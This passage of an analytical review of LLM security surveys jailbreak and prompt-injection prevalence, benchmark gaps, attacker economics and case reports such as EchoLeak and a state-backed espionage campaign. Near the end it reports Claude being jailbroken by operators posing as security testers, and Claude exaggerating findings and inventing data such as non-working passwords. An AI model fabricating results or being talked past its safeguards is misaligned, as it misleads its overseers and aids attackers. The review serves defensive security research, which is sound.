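| Evading a spam filter by practising on a copy | No | Yes | No | Reported to the company; criminal use unconfirmed |
| Faked faces used to send invoices through a Chinese government tax system | No | No | Yes | None |
| Microsoft's alleged copying of Google's search results | No | No | No | None |
| Sound that fools a voice-recognition system | No | Yes | Yes | Academic |

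Seven of the eight cases raised at least one doubt. The most common of the three main objections was that the attack wouldn't give a real attacker what they wanted. For example, the translation attack copied one language pair, while a commercial service covers more than 100 languages. Copying the whole service would take over 5,000 repetitions of the attack, so an attacker might as well build their own.

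However, the tests combine two questions, whether an attack is realistic and whether ordinary controls would have stopped it. In the tax case, criminals stole $77 million by animating photographs of other people to get past a face check. Raff and colleagues say that fingerprints or registration in person would have been safer, and they are probably right. That matters when choosing a defence, but the attack was still realistic because it worked.

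The ratings are also hard to reproduce. Raff and colleagues blame the face-recognition leak on a lapse in basic security, yet they don't mark it as a case where ordinary controls would have been enough. For the spam filter, they say an attacker would have gained little because other parts of the product were still working, and they cite the vendor's own response. They don't report having anyone else rate the cases independently.

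None of the eight cases involves an LLM. Raff and colleagues first published the argument in June 2023, about seven months after ChatGPT's release, and the version presented at a conference in 2025 still has none. They left out attacks that relied only on human effort, such as the Twitter users who taught Microsoft's chatbot Tay to post racist messages in 2016. This exclusion makes sense in a study of attacks that use machine learning, but it would also rule out most jailbreaks written by hand.

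Their reasoning still applies in part. A jailbreak through a chat window is closest to black-box evasion, which they rate as realistic. They also found resistant models most useful when a security breach has already exposed the model or its data, or when customers receive the model and can take it apart. The latter case includes every LLM whose weights anyone can download. For prompt injection, ordinary controls might be enough in many products. An assistant that needs the user's approval before it sends an email is safer even if the model remains easy to fool. Fewer such controls are available for a public chatbot facing jailbreaks, because the harm is in the answer itself.

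### What benchmarks leave out

Researchers usually compare defences on benchmarks, which are fixed collections of test attacks or requests. In *Talk is (Not) Cheap*, Iyer, Jamshidi and colleagues (2026) at the security company Palo Alto Networks checked how much of the range of known attacks the main benchmarks cover. They used an LLM to extract attacks from 932 papers published since 2023, merged duplicates to get 2,521 distinct attacks, and sorted them into a taxonomy of 507 types.

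They then placed the types in a grid. Its four rows are the attacker's aims: getting forbidden answers, hijacking the system or its tools, stealing information, and disrupting the service. Its six columns are techniques, such as persuasion, disguised text, and instructions planted in outside material. A gibberish suffix belongs in the cell for getting forbidden answers with disguised text, and perplexity filters are mainly meant to stop attacks in that cell.

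Three major benchmarks together cover at most six of the 24 cells (25%). HarmBench covers four, all about forbidden answers, while InjecAgent and AgentDojo both cover the same two others, which are about planted instructions. This overlap contradicts Iyer and colleagues' statement that the three benchmarks have no cells in common. Adding AdvBench, JailbreakBench and StrongREJECT brought in no new cells.

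None of the six benchmarks tests attacks that disrupt a service or attacks on a model's internal workings. One published disruption attack made a model produce 46 times as many tokens, which the operator has to pay for. An attack on a model's internal workings succeeded on 96% of a standard list of requests, compared with 69% for GCG, the best-known program for finding gibberish suffixes.

The 25% depends on how one counts the cells. It falls to 17% if two cells that HarmBench covers only partly don't count as covered. Five cells contain no attack types in the taxonomy, although InjecAgent and AgentDojo cover one of them. Excluding all five from the grid gives five of the remaining 19, or 26%. Weighting each cell by its number of attack types raises coverage to about 80%, because the benchmarks concentrate on the cells that researchers have studied most. Iyer and colleagues reject this figure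 because it confuses research attention with the importance of a threat, although counting every cell equally doesn't measure importance either. Weighting the cells by importance would require data on what attackers do and how much harm results, but the grid comes from research papers. Iyer and colleagues also added 106 of the 507 types themselves, from other security literature or by reasoning about what an attacker could do.

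The audit shows what researchers have been studying. GCG appears in 376 of the 932 papers, under 29 different names. Attacks aimed at getting forbidden answers fell from 92% of distinct attacks in the second half of 2023 to 74% in the first half of 2026, while those aimed at hijacking systems and tools rose from 5% to 16%. Attackers may have changed their aims in the same way, but researchers could also have changed focus because companies began to sell assistants with access to tools.

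Iyer and colleagues tested their sorting more thoroughly than Raff and colleagues tested theirs. Two people who sorted the same 115 attacks chose the same cell 86.1% of the time. When a different LLM repeated the sorting for 200 attacks, its answers matched the first LLM's on the attacker's aim in 94.5% of cases and on the exact cell in 80.5%. These checks show that the categories are fairly clear, but nobody rated whether the attacks in a given cell are realistic.

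Iyer and colleagues' collection of papers is also incomplete. They compared it with the reference list of a separate survey and found that it contained only eight of the list's 26 relevant attack papers. The taxonomy already included the techniques in the other 18, because papers in the collection cited them. The missing papers therefore affect the counts more than the list of attack types.

### Characterising threats before testing defences

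In November 2025, about 40 researchers met for a week at Dagstuhl, a computer science centre in Germany, to discuss LLM security. Günnemann, Laskov and colleagues edited the meeting's report, *Security and Privacy of Large Language Models*. One working group concluded that the field "lacks a systematic characterization of threats" to LLM applications, particularly of the risks to a business and the attacker's motivation and effort.

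The group proposed that a company start with what it could lose, then work out how someone could cause that loss, who might try, and how likely and severe each scenario is. Only then would it choose defences. It could look at the easiest route for an attacker or at all the routes together, and the results can differ a great deal. If a system has ten independent routes and an attacker has a 10% chance on each, the easiest route suggests a risk of 10%, but the chance that at least one works is

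1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65%.

Another working group, on benchmarks, agreed that many attacks and defences aren't relevant enough to real systems. Like Gilmer and colleagues, it noted that whether an attack must be hard to notice depends on the context. But it warned against using economic arguments to limit benchmarks artificially, because some real attackers may have no fixed budget. It called for attacks that can break defences in general, and for defences that are secure by design.

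The two groups gave advice for different tasks. A company with limited money has to rank its risks, so it needs to know what attackers want and what resources they have. A researcher testing whether a defence can fail should use the strongest attack available, as Nasr and colleagues did.

This agreement about realism is weaker evidence than it looks, because the same people contributed to several of the sources. Grosse led the 2023 survey, co-wrote the survey of chatbot users and belonged to the working group on benchmarks, which cited the 2023 survey. Hyrum Anderson belonged to the other group and co-wrote *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*. Raff and colleagues build on that paper's analysis of the research literature.

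To rank the scenarios, the company also needs a likelihood for each one. The Dagstuhl group offered a way to combine likelihoods but no data to estimate them. In a talk at the same meeting, Grosse suggested reporting of AI security incidents as one possible way forward. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026), which Grosse co-wrote, discusses such reporting for compromised AI agents.

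## Records of how people use and attack deployed systems

Records of what people send to deployed systems are the most direct source of the likelihoods that the Dagstuhl group lacked. They also show what normal users send, which a filter has to let through. Companies keep most of these records private, so outside researchers have had to collect their own.

### What people type into chatbots

Researchers can collect conversations by offering free access to a chatbot. For *WildChat*, Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) put two free chatbots online, built on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and required users to agree that their conversations could be published. Between April 2023 and the end of April 2024, they collected about a million conversations from 204,736 internet addresses. LMSYS-Chat-1M, which is about as large, came from a public demo of one model and from Chatbot Arena, a website for comparing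 models. It covers 25 models but includes little information about the users, as *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (2026) points out.

Zhao and colleagues compared both collections with Open Assistant, whose prompts volunteers wrote:

| Collection | English | German | Average user message | User messages flagged as toxic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Open Assistant | 56% | 3.9% | 33 tokens | 0.5% |
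| LMSYS-Chat-1M | 78% | 1.5% | 70 tokens | 3.1% |
| WildChat | 53% | 1.3% | 296 tokens | 6.1% |

The perplexity threshold in the earlier example was set using OASST1 prompts, which volunteers wrote for Open Assistant. WildChat messages are about nine times as long on average, so a filter that suits the volunteers' prompts may block many more of the messages people send when they want something done.

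Boreiko and colleagues' filter rejected 0.3% of English queries and 29% of German ones. At those rates, it would block German messages equal to 0.38% of all WildChat traffic and English messages equal to only 0.16%, although WildChat contains 40 times as much English. Chinese and Russian make up another 25% of the traffic. If the filter rejected them as often as German, it would block a further 7% of all messages.

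Length matters too. If windows fail independently, as in the earlier example of a pasted contract, the chance that the filter blocks a message of 296 tokens (37 windows) is

1 − 0.999³⁷ ≈ 3.6%,

compared with about 0.4% for the 30-token prompts on which Boreiko and colleagues checked their threshold. Most WildChat messages face a smaller risk than 3.6%, because a few enormous ones pull the average up (the standard deviation is 1,609 tokens). Few people type thousands of words to a chatbot, so the enormous messages probably contain pasted text.

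In a sample of 1,000 conversations, 6.7% of the English ones were about coding. A filter allowed to block one in a thousand conversations would reach that limit by blocking 1.5% of the coding conversations alone.

It's also unclear whose input counts as normal. *WildVis* (2024) found a cluster of WildChat users writing prompts for the image generator Midjourney, and a cluster of chemistry questions in LMSYS-Chat-1M. Midjourney prompts are often strings of keywords, which a person might not call natural text even though the user is doing nothing wrong. WildChat also required no account, which may have attracted people who wanted to stay anonymous. A bank's assistant would receive quite different input from either collection.

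A newer version, WildChat-4.8M, runs to July 2025. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) removed 677,000 conversations from it, leaving 2.5 million, but the later months contained huge spikes of traffic that didn't look like conversation. The paper therefore used only data from before September 2024, so its picture of normal use leaves out the most recent conversations. A company whose customers connect their own programs to its model might want to keep the spikes, because automated messages are part of its normal input. The paper's other source, logs from Microsoft's Bing Copilot, isn't public.

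### Jailbreaks that people copy

Zhao and colleagues also looked for jailbreaks in WildChat and found that many were exact copies of prompts circulating online. The seven most prominent appear 9,845 times in 2.6 million turns, or about once in 270 turns. This is 37 times the rate assumed in the earlier perplexity filter example, which was one attack in 10,000 messages, and the full rate would be higher because this count leaves out other jailbreaks. A service that requires accounts and bans people might receive far fewer.

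At most 0.6% of the IP addresses in WildChat used any of the seven jailbreak prompts, while a quarter of the weekly users Grosse and Ebert surveyed had tried to get round a refusal. These figures are compatible because the survey also counted people who simply argued with the chatbot. Some people who copied a jailbreak used it repeatedly. The Narotica prompt appeared 3,903 times from only 211 addresses.

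The most widely shared prompt, Do Anything Now, succeeded 16% of the time, and the other six between 38% and 71%. An attempt counted as a success if an automatic check flagged the answer as toxic. Prompts with names such as NsfwGPT and EroticaChan do well on this measure, and 88.5% of the user turns that OpenAI's checker flagged were sexual. The rates are weak evidence of whether the same prompts would get a model to explain how to make a weapon.

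Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Do Anything Now*, collected 15,140 prompts, posted between December 2022 and December 2023, from Reddit, the chat platform Discord, three websites and two existing datasets. They counted 1,405 of these as jailbreaks, mostly because users had labelled them that way. Of the 803 accounts that posted jailbreaks, 632 did so only once, but 28 worked on theirs for more than 100 days and produced about nine each. The jailbreaks averaged 555 tokens, one and a half times as long as other prompts, and used techniques such as deception and invented scenarios.

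This suggests that people mostly share jailbreaks written in ordinary language, but it doesn't reliably show how common machine-optimised text is. Someone who runs a search program may have little reason to post the result on a site where people swap role-play prompts. *JailbreaksOverTime* assumes that attackers write jailbreaks by hand, partly because optimised attacks are "less prevalent". Critics of the perplexity threat model ask for this kind of justification, based on what attackers do. But the paper gives no count, and its data couldn't provide one, because it took jailbreaks from a website where users voted for their favourites and from Shen and colleagues' collection, after correcting labels that it calls inaccurate.

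A larger study, *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking* (Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian, 2025), compared the language of conversations from WildChat, LMSYS-Chat-1M and four other collections, two of them from red-teaming events at the DEF CON hacker conference. It sampled 103,981 of 2.2 million conversations and computed 12 measures of complexity, including the logarithm of perplexity, which measures how unpredictable each message was to a small language model.

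Cliff's delta measures each difference as the chance that a random jailbreak scores higher than a random normal conversation, minus the chance that it scores lower. The average over 36 comparisons was 0.016. The largest was 0.20, for length, meaning the jailbreak was longer in about 60% of pairs. The difference in unpredictability was negligible, so a perplexity filter could hardly have distinguished jailbreaks from normal conversations.

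However, Creo and colleagues counted a conversation as an attempted jailbreak if the user's words were toxic, regardless of what the user wanted. Someone who swore at the chatbot could therefore count as an attacker, while someone who politely asked for a nerve agent recipe would not. A polite request with a gibberish suffix would probably be counted as normal too, so the study can't show that gibberish attacks are rare.

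Creo and colleagues conclude that there is a limit to how complex users' attacks get and that there is no endless arms race. Companies still need to update their defences, because new jailbreaks can use different words without being more complex. In *JailbreaksOverTime*, a detector trained on the first month's data missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later.

### Instructions planted on web pages

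Prompt injections on public web pages are easier to count, because anyone can search the pages. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) searched about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. They searched these 1.2 billion pages automatically for 3,963 phrases such as "ignore previous instructions", and two people reviewed the matches. Of the 27,860 matches, 12,075 were real injections. Many of the others were in tutorials or articles about prompt injection.

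The real injections were on 9,676 pages, or about one page in 124,000. An assistant that read 100 random pages a day would come across one every three to four years. But assistants don't read pages at random, and an attacker can put an injection where assistants are likely to look.

Khodayari and colleagues found another 3,312 injections through two search engines for internet-connected servers. They sorted all 15,387 injections by apparent aim, and an injection can have more than one aim.

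| Apparent aim | Injections | Hosts (roughly, websites) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Disrupting the AI system, mostly by making it produce garbage | 8,894 | 1,864 |
| Protecting personal or copyrighted material | 4,093 | 1,795 |
| Revealing that a visitor is an AI system | 3,096 | 245 |
| Unclear | 2,632 | 121 |
| Promoting a product, website or person | 1,521 | 139 |
| Stealing information | 13 | 10 |

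Website operators planted 80.6% of the injections found in Common Crawl, while commenters planted only 1.8%. The most common injection is an instruction to output a list of random numbers. Khodayari and colleagues class this as offensive, but a site owner who wants to keep AI scrapers away might well call it self-defence. Attackers who want the user's files or money seem to be rare on public web pages, although threat models for assistants usually assume them.

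However, the count of 13 is a minimum, because a competent thief might avoid well-known phrases, show the injection only to AI systems, or send it by email. One successful theft could also do more harm than thousands of demands for random numbers.

Khodayari and colleagues gave 13 models pages containing 100 of the injections, each in four formats, and asked for summaries. The models obeyed the injection in 81 of 5,200 runs (1.6%). The rate was 3.9% for pages reduced to plain text, probably because this removed the signs that the instruction had been hidden from human readers. In six runs, the model recognised the injection but still obeyed it. The tests covered only summarising, so an assistant with tools and its own safeguards could do better or worse.

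Google also searched Common Crawl for known phrases, sorted the matches with its Gemini model, and then had people review them. It found pranks, advice to AI systems on how to summarise a page, attempts to promote a business and attempts to keep AI systems out. It found few attempts to steal data or delete files, and these looked mostly like experiments or pranks by individuals.

Google reports that malicious injections rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but it gives no absolute numbers. If the counts were small, such as a rise from 50 to 66, the increase could easily be chance. According to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*, neither Google nor the security company Forcepoint found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns. Forcepoint did see the same templates on several domains and took this as a sign of organised tools, but copying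 would also explain it. In Khodayari and colleagues' data, 54 templates account for 95% of all injections.

Unit 42, the research arm of Palo Alto Networks, found that 14.2% of the injections in its own monitoring data were attempts to destroy data and 6.2% were attempts to make unauthorised payments. In Khodayari and colleagues' collection, only about 1% of injections contained destructive commands. Unit 42 doesn't say how many injections its percentages are based on, and Palo Alto Networks sells protection against such attacks. The percentages also describe what the injections were meant to do and don't show that any succeeded.

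Unit 42 classed 85.2% of the injections as social engineering, such as false claims of authority, and 1.8% as garbled text. The garbled category covers broken phrases and odd punctuation, which need not come from a search program. The two Common Crawl searches can add little evidence about wording because they looked for known phrases and would have missed an injection made up entirely of gibberish.

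### What detection leaves out

AI companies can see far more than these researchers, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google publish reports on accounts they have caught misusing their models. These reports can establish that a type of misuse occurs, but estimating how common it is also requires knowing what share of it the company catches.

Suppose 900 clumsy fraudsters and 100 careful ones use a chatbot, and the company catches half of the clumsy ones but only 2% of the careful ones. Its report will describe 450 clumsy fraudsters and two careful ones. Careful fraudsters make up 10% of the total but only 0.4% of reported cases. Readers might underestimate how often attackers use sophisticated methods because the company rarely detects them. A better detector could also make misuse appear to have risen.

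A company can estimate some of what it misses by comparing two detectors, much as biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking some and seeing how many turn up in a second catch. If one detector flags *a* messages, another flags *b*, and *m* are on both lists, the total is about

*a* · *b* / *m*,

provided that the detectors make their mistakes independently. In WildChat, one tool flagged 8.12% of user turns as toxic, another flagged 6.05%, and both flagged 3.73%. This gives an estimate of 13.2%, although the two tools together flagged only 10.46%, so they would have missed about a fifth of the toxic messages.

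The calculation assumes that every flag was correct, and Zhao and colleagues found that most of the flags they checked were correct. The assumption of independence is more doubtful. If both tools respond to offensive words, both will miss a harmful request in polite language, and the estimate will be too low. Two jailbreak detectors trained on the same published attacks would have the same problem.

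Reading a random sample of conversations avoids this dependence on detectors, but it takes a lot of work. If one message in 10,000 is an attack, reviewers have to read about 30,000 messages to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one attack. They would also read many people's private conversations, and could still miss an attacker who splits a request into harmless-looking parts across several accounts.

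### Software flaws that nobody exploits

People who protect ordinary computers have better records of attacks than people who protect language models. Software flaws get public identification numbers, and security companies record attempts to exploit them. *The Work-Averse Cyberattacker Model* (Allodi, Massacci and Williams, 2021) cites earlier research which found that attackers on the web had used only about 100 of 50,000 known flaws. That count is old, and the number of published flaws has since grown several times over.

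Defenders now try to predict which flaws attackers will use. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System, maintained by the security organisation FIRST, estimates the probability that someone will try to exploit each published flaw in the next 30 days. Anyone with good attack records can check these forecasts. If 1,000 flaws each have a score of 5%, attackers should try to exploit about 50 of them within 30 days, and if they try only five, the scores were too high.

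Allodi and colleagues wanted to explain why attackers leave so many flaws alone. Their explanation is that writing a new exploit takes work, and attackers avoid the work while an old one still pays. If a share *θ* of *N* computers has a certain flaw, and owners fix it at rate *λ*, the number still open to attack after time *t* is

*N* · *θ* · e^(−*λt*).

Allodi and colleagues mention that it can take more than six months to fix 90% of the vulnerable computers. If 90% of the remaining computers were fixed every six months, 1% would still be vulnerable after a year. An attacker who already has the exploit can keep using it against those computers with almost no extra effort.

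The best time to add a new exploit is

*T\** = (1/*δ*) · log[*C*/*r* − (*δ*/(*λ* + *δ*)) · Δ*θ* · *N*],

where *C* is the cost of developing it, *r* is the income from one computer, Δ*θ* is the extra share of computers that it would open up, and *δ* is how strongly the attacker prefers money now to money later. (The formula applies if the expression in square brackets is at least 1.) Attackers wait longer if the exploit costs more, and less long if it pays more or reaches more new victims. A second flaw in the same version of a program opens up no new computers, so Δ*θ* is zero and attackers have little reason to bother with it.

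The all-powerful attacker that Dolev and Yao assumed is a special case of this model in which new exploits cost nothing, so attackers can add them whenever they like. Whether that assumption is realistic depends on the cost of an attack, which researchers can sometimes measure.

Allodi and colleagues tested the model on records, extracted in 2013, from more than a million computers with Symantec's security software. They looked at pairs of attacks in sequence. The model predicts that the second attack will usually exploit the same flaw as the first, less often a flaw in another version of the program, and hardly ever a different flaw in the same version. This prediction held for browser plug-ins, but results for server software were mixed. For office software, the second attack always exploited the same flaw as the first. Among pairs of attacks 1,000 days apart, about 20% still used the same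 exploit.

Internet Explorer was an exception, with many attacks on a second flaw in the same version. Allodi and colleagues traced this to one pair of flaws, where the second exploit was almost a copy of the first. Without that pair, the results matched the prediction. Copying an exploit takes almost no effort, so the explanation fits the model, but the researchers proposed it after seeing the result.

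They also acknowledge other possible explanations. Perhaps only a few people can write exploits, and they are short of time, or perhaps attackers have trouble finding suppliers for the other parts of an attack. The measured variables explain only about 10% of the variation in how many computers were attacked. The model covers mass attacks, not groups that pick a few valuable targets and prepare carefully for each.

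### How far the precedent carries over

Some observed attacks on language models look like work aversion. People paste in famous jailbreaks instead of writing their own, and a few templates account for most prompt injections found on web pages. Of the pages with injections that the Internet Archive had also saved a year earlier, 66% already contained an injection then. One of the most effective jailbreaks that Shen and colleagues found had been online for more than 240 days.

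Testing the idea properly would be harder than it was for software flaws, because jailbreaks have no public catalogue and it isn't clear when two of them are the same. Shen and colleagues found that after an OpenAI update in November 2023, 70.9% of their jailbreak prompts succeeded less than 10% of the time. Changing 10% of the words in the most effective prompts then raised the success rate of those prompts from 48% to 86%. A catalogue could list the reworded prompts as new attacks or as variants of old ones, and the share of known jailbreaks that anyone uses would depend on that choice.

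The experiment also suggests that *C* can be very small. If attackers can repair a jailbreak by rewording a few sentences, then under the model they have little reason to wait. The long delays in the Symantec records may not apply to jailbreaks of this kind. A universal jailbreak that takes experts many hours to develop is closer to a traditional exploit.

Fixes also spread differently for language models than for other software. Computer owners install updates at different times, so an exploit works on fewer computers over time. A company that runs a chatbot can change it for everyone in a day, so all users of an old jailbreak need a new one at once. For a model that people have downloaded, *λ* can be zero, because nobody has to install an update and the jailbreak keeps working.

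Outsiders also lack an equivalent of Symantec's records. Symantec sold security software for other companies' products and let researchers study attacks on more than a million machines, whereas the records of jailbreaks mostly belong to the companies whose models people attack. With access to those records, researchers could build a prediction score for jailbreaks by estimating how likely each newly published prompt is to appear in real traffic within 30 days, then checking whether it did. To predict harm as well, they would need someone to judge whether the models' answers were useful.

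### Defences built from observed attacks

Swanda, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Rapidly Developing and Deploying Protection*, base a defence on known attacks. They say that no known approach can prevent new kinds of attack on LLMs, and they compare their system to malware protection, which reduces risk without guaranteeing immunity. One part of the system gathers intelligence about emerging threats and turns it into protections. A second collects and monitors data, and a third sends out updated detectors without interrupting customers' work.

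With this approach, a company doesn't have to predict which attacks people will use, but it has to react quickly. If people use a new jailbreak 500 times a day and an update takes three days, they will use it 1,500 times before the update. Cutting the delay to one day prevents 1,000 of those uses. No update can prevent uses that happen before anyone notices the attack. Those uses may be acceptable if most people use the jailbreak to get erotica, but not if a single answer could help someone build a biological weapon.

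*JailbreaksOverTime* tested a detector that retrained itself every week on its own labels, without new labels from people. It missed 0.3% of jailbreaks, compared with 4% for a detector that was never updated, and both wrongly flagged 0.1% of normal prompts. Retraining worked because the jailbreaks in the data changed slowly, and the paper assumes that attackers don't know about the detector or don't try to evade it. If a new kind of attack appears, the detector may label it harmless and then train on that wrong label. The paper therefore adds the detector mentioned earlier, which judges prompts by their effects and caught machine-optimised attacks that were not in the training data.

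A perplexity filter can stop a gibberish attack the first time anyone uses it, but it may never catch a jailbreak written in fluent prose, however often people send it. A company could run the filter alongside detectors built from observed attacks and record what each catches. If the filter caught almost nothing, the company still couldn't tell whether switching it off was safe. Attackers might have no interest in gibberish, or they might have stopped using it because of the filter.

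## Case reports of real attacks

A case report describes a single attack in detail, usually including what the attacker did and what resulted. One case is enough to show that an attack works on a real system. If a criminal or a spy carried it out, the case also refutes the assumption that nobody would bother with that kind of attack.

A case report can't show how common an attack is, because nobody knows what share of attacks becomes public. We would expect one published case if two attacks took place and half became public, but also if 1,000 took place and one in 1,000 did. Novelty also affects which cases are published, because a company has more reason to write up the first attack of its kind than the five-hundredth.

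### Phishing pages that confused a detector

*Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) is a major source of the view that real attackers use simple methods, which it argues from case studies. A gradient here is calculated from a model's weights and shows which small changes to an input would most increase the model's error. GCG, the program that finds gibberish suffixes, uses gradients. The paper's evidence predates the wide use of LLMs, since its data come from 2021 and 2022 and it came out in December 2022, a month after ChatGPT's release.

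Apruzzese and colleagues first searched the AI Incident Database, which held more than 1,600 reports of AI failures in August 2022. The search term "evasion" returned two results, and "adversarial machine learning" returned six. They then asked a security company for records from its detector of phishing pages, which imitate well-known websites to steal passwords. The detector uses several image classifiers, for example to recognise logos, and sends human analysts the pages it can't classify with confidence.

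In July 2022 the detector passed on 9,174 pages connected with the 40 websites that phishers targeted most. Two of the researchers reviewed 4,600 of these to find 100 that someone might have designed to fool the detector. Most of the others were unlike anything in the detector's training data, such as a page with a company's new logo.

| What the phisher did | Pages out of 100 |
| --- | --- |
| Changed the style of the company's name | 25 |
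| Blurred the logo | 23 |
| Cropped the logo or other content | 20 |
| Left out the company's name | 16 |
| Left out the logo | 13 |
| Used a different logo | 12 |
| Stretched the logo | 11 |
| Repeated or overlaid forms and images | 10 |
| Added a background pattern | 8 |
| Disguised the words "log in" | 6 |
| Masked part of the page | 3 |

The numbers add up to 147 because some pages combined several tricks. Phishers have used many of these tricks for decades to stop software from reading text in images, and none requires computing a gradient. Apruzzese and colleagues concluded that the phishers chose low-effort methods because those methods worked.

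The paper's title makes a stronger claim than its conclusion, which ends with "perhaps real attackers do compute gradients—but we cannot prove it yet!" Nobody can tell from a blurred logo how the phisher came up with it. The sample could also have missed gradient-based attacks. Someone who computes gradients usually wants the classifier to be confidently wrong, and the analysts never saw pages that the detector confidently passed. Even among the uncertain pages, reviewers would have seen nothing unusual in a page whose changes were too small to notice. The study is good evidence that phishers use simple tricks with some success, but weaker evidence that none of them use anything more sophisticated.

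Text is somewhat easier to investigate. A company could run a perplexity filter on its logs and have people read what it flags. This would catch most raw gibberish suffixes, but attacks that a program had optimised to pass the filter would be much harder to find.

### A social network and a contest

Another case study describes Facebook's defences against spam, which have four layers. The first three check whether a program is sending the request, whether the account is fake or stolen, and whether its behaviour differs from that of normal users. The fourth is a classifier that reads the post. A further stage decides whether to ban the account, remove the post, test whether the user is human, or wait. A spammer who gets blocked usually can't tell which layer was responsible. Research papers often assume instead that a spammer faces only the classifier, which immediately allows or blocks the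 post.

An attack that needs thousands of quick queries would therefore run into the first layer before the attacker learned much about the classifier. Apruzzese and colleagues describe the defences a spammer has to get past, but they don't explain how spammers try to do so, and they give no figures for how many attacks each layer stops.

They also analysed a 42-day anti-phishing contest held in August and September 2021. Contestants had to alter ten phishing pages so that seven detectors would not flag them, without changing how the pages looked. Four teams evaded every detector with every page, and the organisers ranked them by how many queries they sent: 320, 343, 608 and 9,982.

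The winners needed the fewest queries, fewer than five for each of the 70 successes, but their attack was among the slowest. They were two people from the security company Kaspersky who finished on the last day, while the third-placed contestant worked alone and finished on day 12. That is 84 person-days against 12, but the difference in actual work was smaller because the winners deliberately waited to see how others were doing. The fourth team probably automated its 9,982 queries, which would have taken little human effort.

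A limit of 1,000 queries would have stopped only the fourth team, whose method was probably the easiest to repeat. The other three relied on knowing how web pages work, which a query limit does little to counter. Researchers who report only the number of queries leave out most of what such an attack requires.

### What researchers were studying instead

To find out how closely research matched these cases, Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed every paper on attacks against machine learning, or defences against them, at the four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021. In a talk about the work, they gave the total as 88 out of 1,549 papers. Of the 88, 89% considered only neural networks, 63% ran their tests on images, and 5% looked at malware, phishing or network intrusion. Only 20% experimented on real systems.

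The papers said little about costs, and 27% didn't mention economics. Others counted queries or computing time, but only three gave a figure in dollars, and none counted the attacker's working hours. Even basic terms were inconsistent. Two papers described much the same attacker, who knows everything about a model except its training data, but one called this white-box and the other gray-box.

Apruzzese and colleagues want a threat model to specify what the attacker knows about each component of a system and can read or change there. Boreiko and colleagues do this for two components of a chatbot service, the model and the input filter. A full description would also cover any checks on the model's answers and monitoring of accounts.

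Apruzzese and colleagues also want threat models to include costs. The designer estimates a rough likelihood of attack by comparing what an attack would earn the attacker with what it would cost. Likelihood and damage together give the risk, which the designer uses to decide whether a defence is worth its cost. The paper illustrates this with labels such as "low" and "high" but offers no way to put numbers on them. It quotes Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, who thought that optimising an input was cheap for a criminal and that the main expense was building a tool that could produce varied attacks without recognisable marks.

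Apruzzese and colleagues still consider it appropriate for research to assume an attacker with perfect knowledge, and reasonable for companies to put common threats first. They warn against assuming an attacker who has very little access but uses a sophisticated method when a simpler one would achieve the same goal. They also ask researchers and companies to collaborate more, and researchers to publish their code, as 51% of the papers did.

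*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) cites the finding to argue that gradient attacks are impractical against systems that detect network intrusions. That may be right, since outsiders can't normally query such systems, but the phishing pages from July 2022 provide little evidence about network intrusions in 2026. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) points out that an attacker without gradients can change an input at random, keep whatever works best and repeat. The result may be just as strange as anything GCG produces, so even proof that attackers never compute gradients wouldn't show that they never send optimised text.

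### A flaw with no known victims

In January 2025 Aim Security found a way to steal data through Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can read a company's emails and files. Aim told Microsoft at the time and published the details in June, after Microsoft had fixed the flaw, according to SiliconANGLE's *Aim Security details first known AI zero-click exploit targeting Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2025).

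The attack, which Aim named EchoLeak, was a prompt injection. The attacker needed to send one email to someone at the target company and have a server ready to receive the data. The recipient didn't have to click on anything. Reddy and Gujral's *EchoLeak* describes how the attack chained several bypasses, including one that got the email past Microsoft's prompt injection classifier.

The email didn't look enough like an injection for that classifier to catch it, but it may still have differed from normal text. It used special formatting for links, so a perplexity filter on incoming mail might have flagged it, along with many legitimate emails.

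A threat model for indirect prompt injection would have covered EchoLeak in general terms, but one for chatbot jailbreaks would have missed it, because the user was the victim rather than the attacker. Willison (2025), in *Breaking down 'EchoLeak'*, calls it an extended variant of attacks already seen in a dozen products. He says the danger arises whenever a system can access private data, reads text that an attacker can influence and can send data out. A company can check a product for these conditions without knowing how attackers behave.

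The Hacker News' *Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Exposes Microsoft 365 Copilot Data Without User Interaction* (2025) reported no evidence that anyone had used the EchoLeak flaw maliciously. The case therefore shows that such an attack was possible in a widely used product and that security researchers found it worth looking for. Researchers gain publicity and customers from such a discovery, while a thief has to profit from the data. The lack of known victims is only moderately reassuring, because the flaw existed for months and people who had clicked on nothing would have had little reason to suspect a theft.

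### Spies who posed as security testers

The second case has a real attacker. In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected a group using Claude Code, its programming assistant, to break into organisations' networks. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies and government agencies, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

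Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, while the human operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results and approving the next step. The group mostly used standard, freely available tools and wrote code to connect them to Claude. Claude also slowed the group down by exaggerating what it had found and sometimes making up data, including passwords that didn't work.

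To get past Claude's training, the operators claimed to work for legitimate security firms that were testing their clients' defences. They also split the attack into small technical tasks that looked legitimate individually. They needed accounts, a plausible story and software to keep track of the operation, but no access to Claude's weights. A perplexity filter would have been unlikely to flag these requests, except perhaps where they contained code, which honest security testers also send.

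| Threat model | Copilot email | Espionage campaign |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One typed message that passes a perplexity filter (Boreiko and colleagues) | No, the text arrives by email | Only one request at a time |
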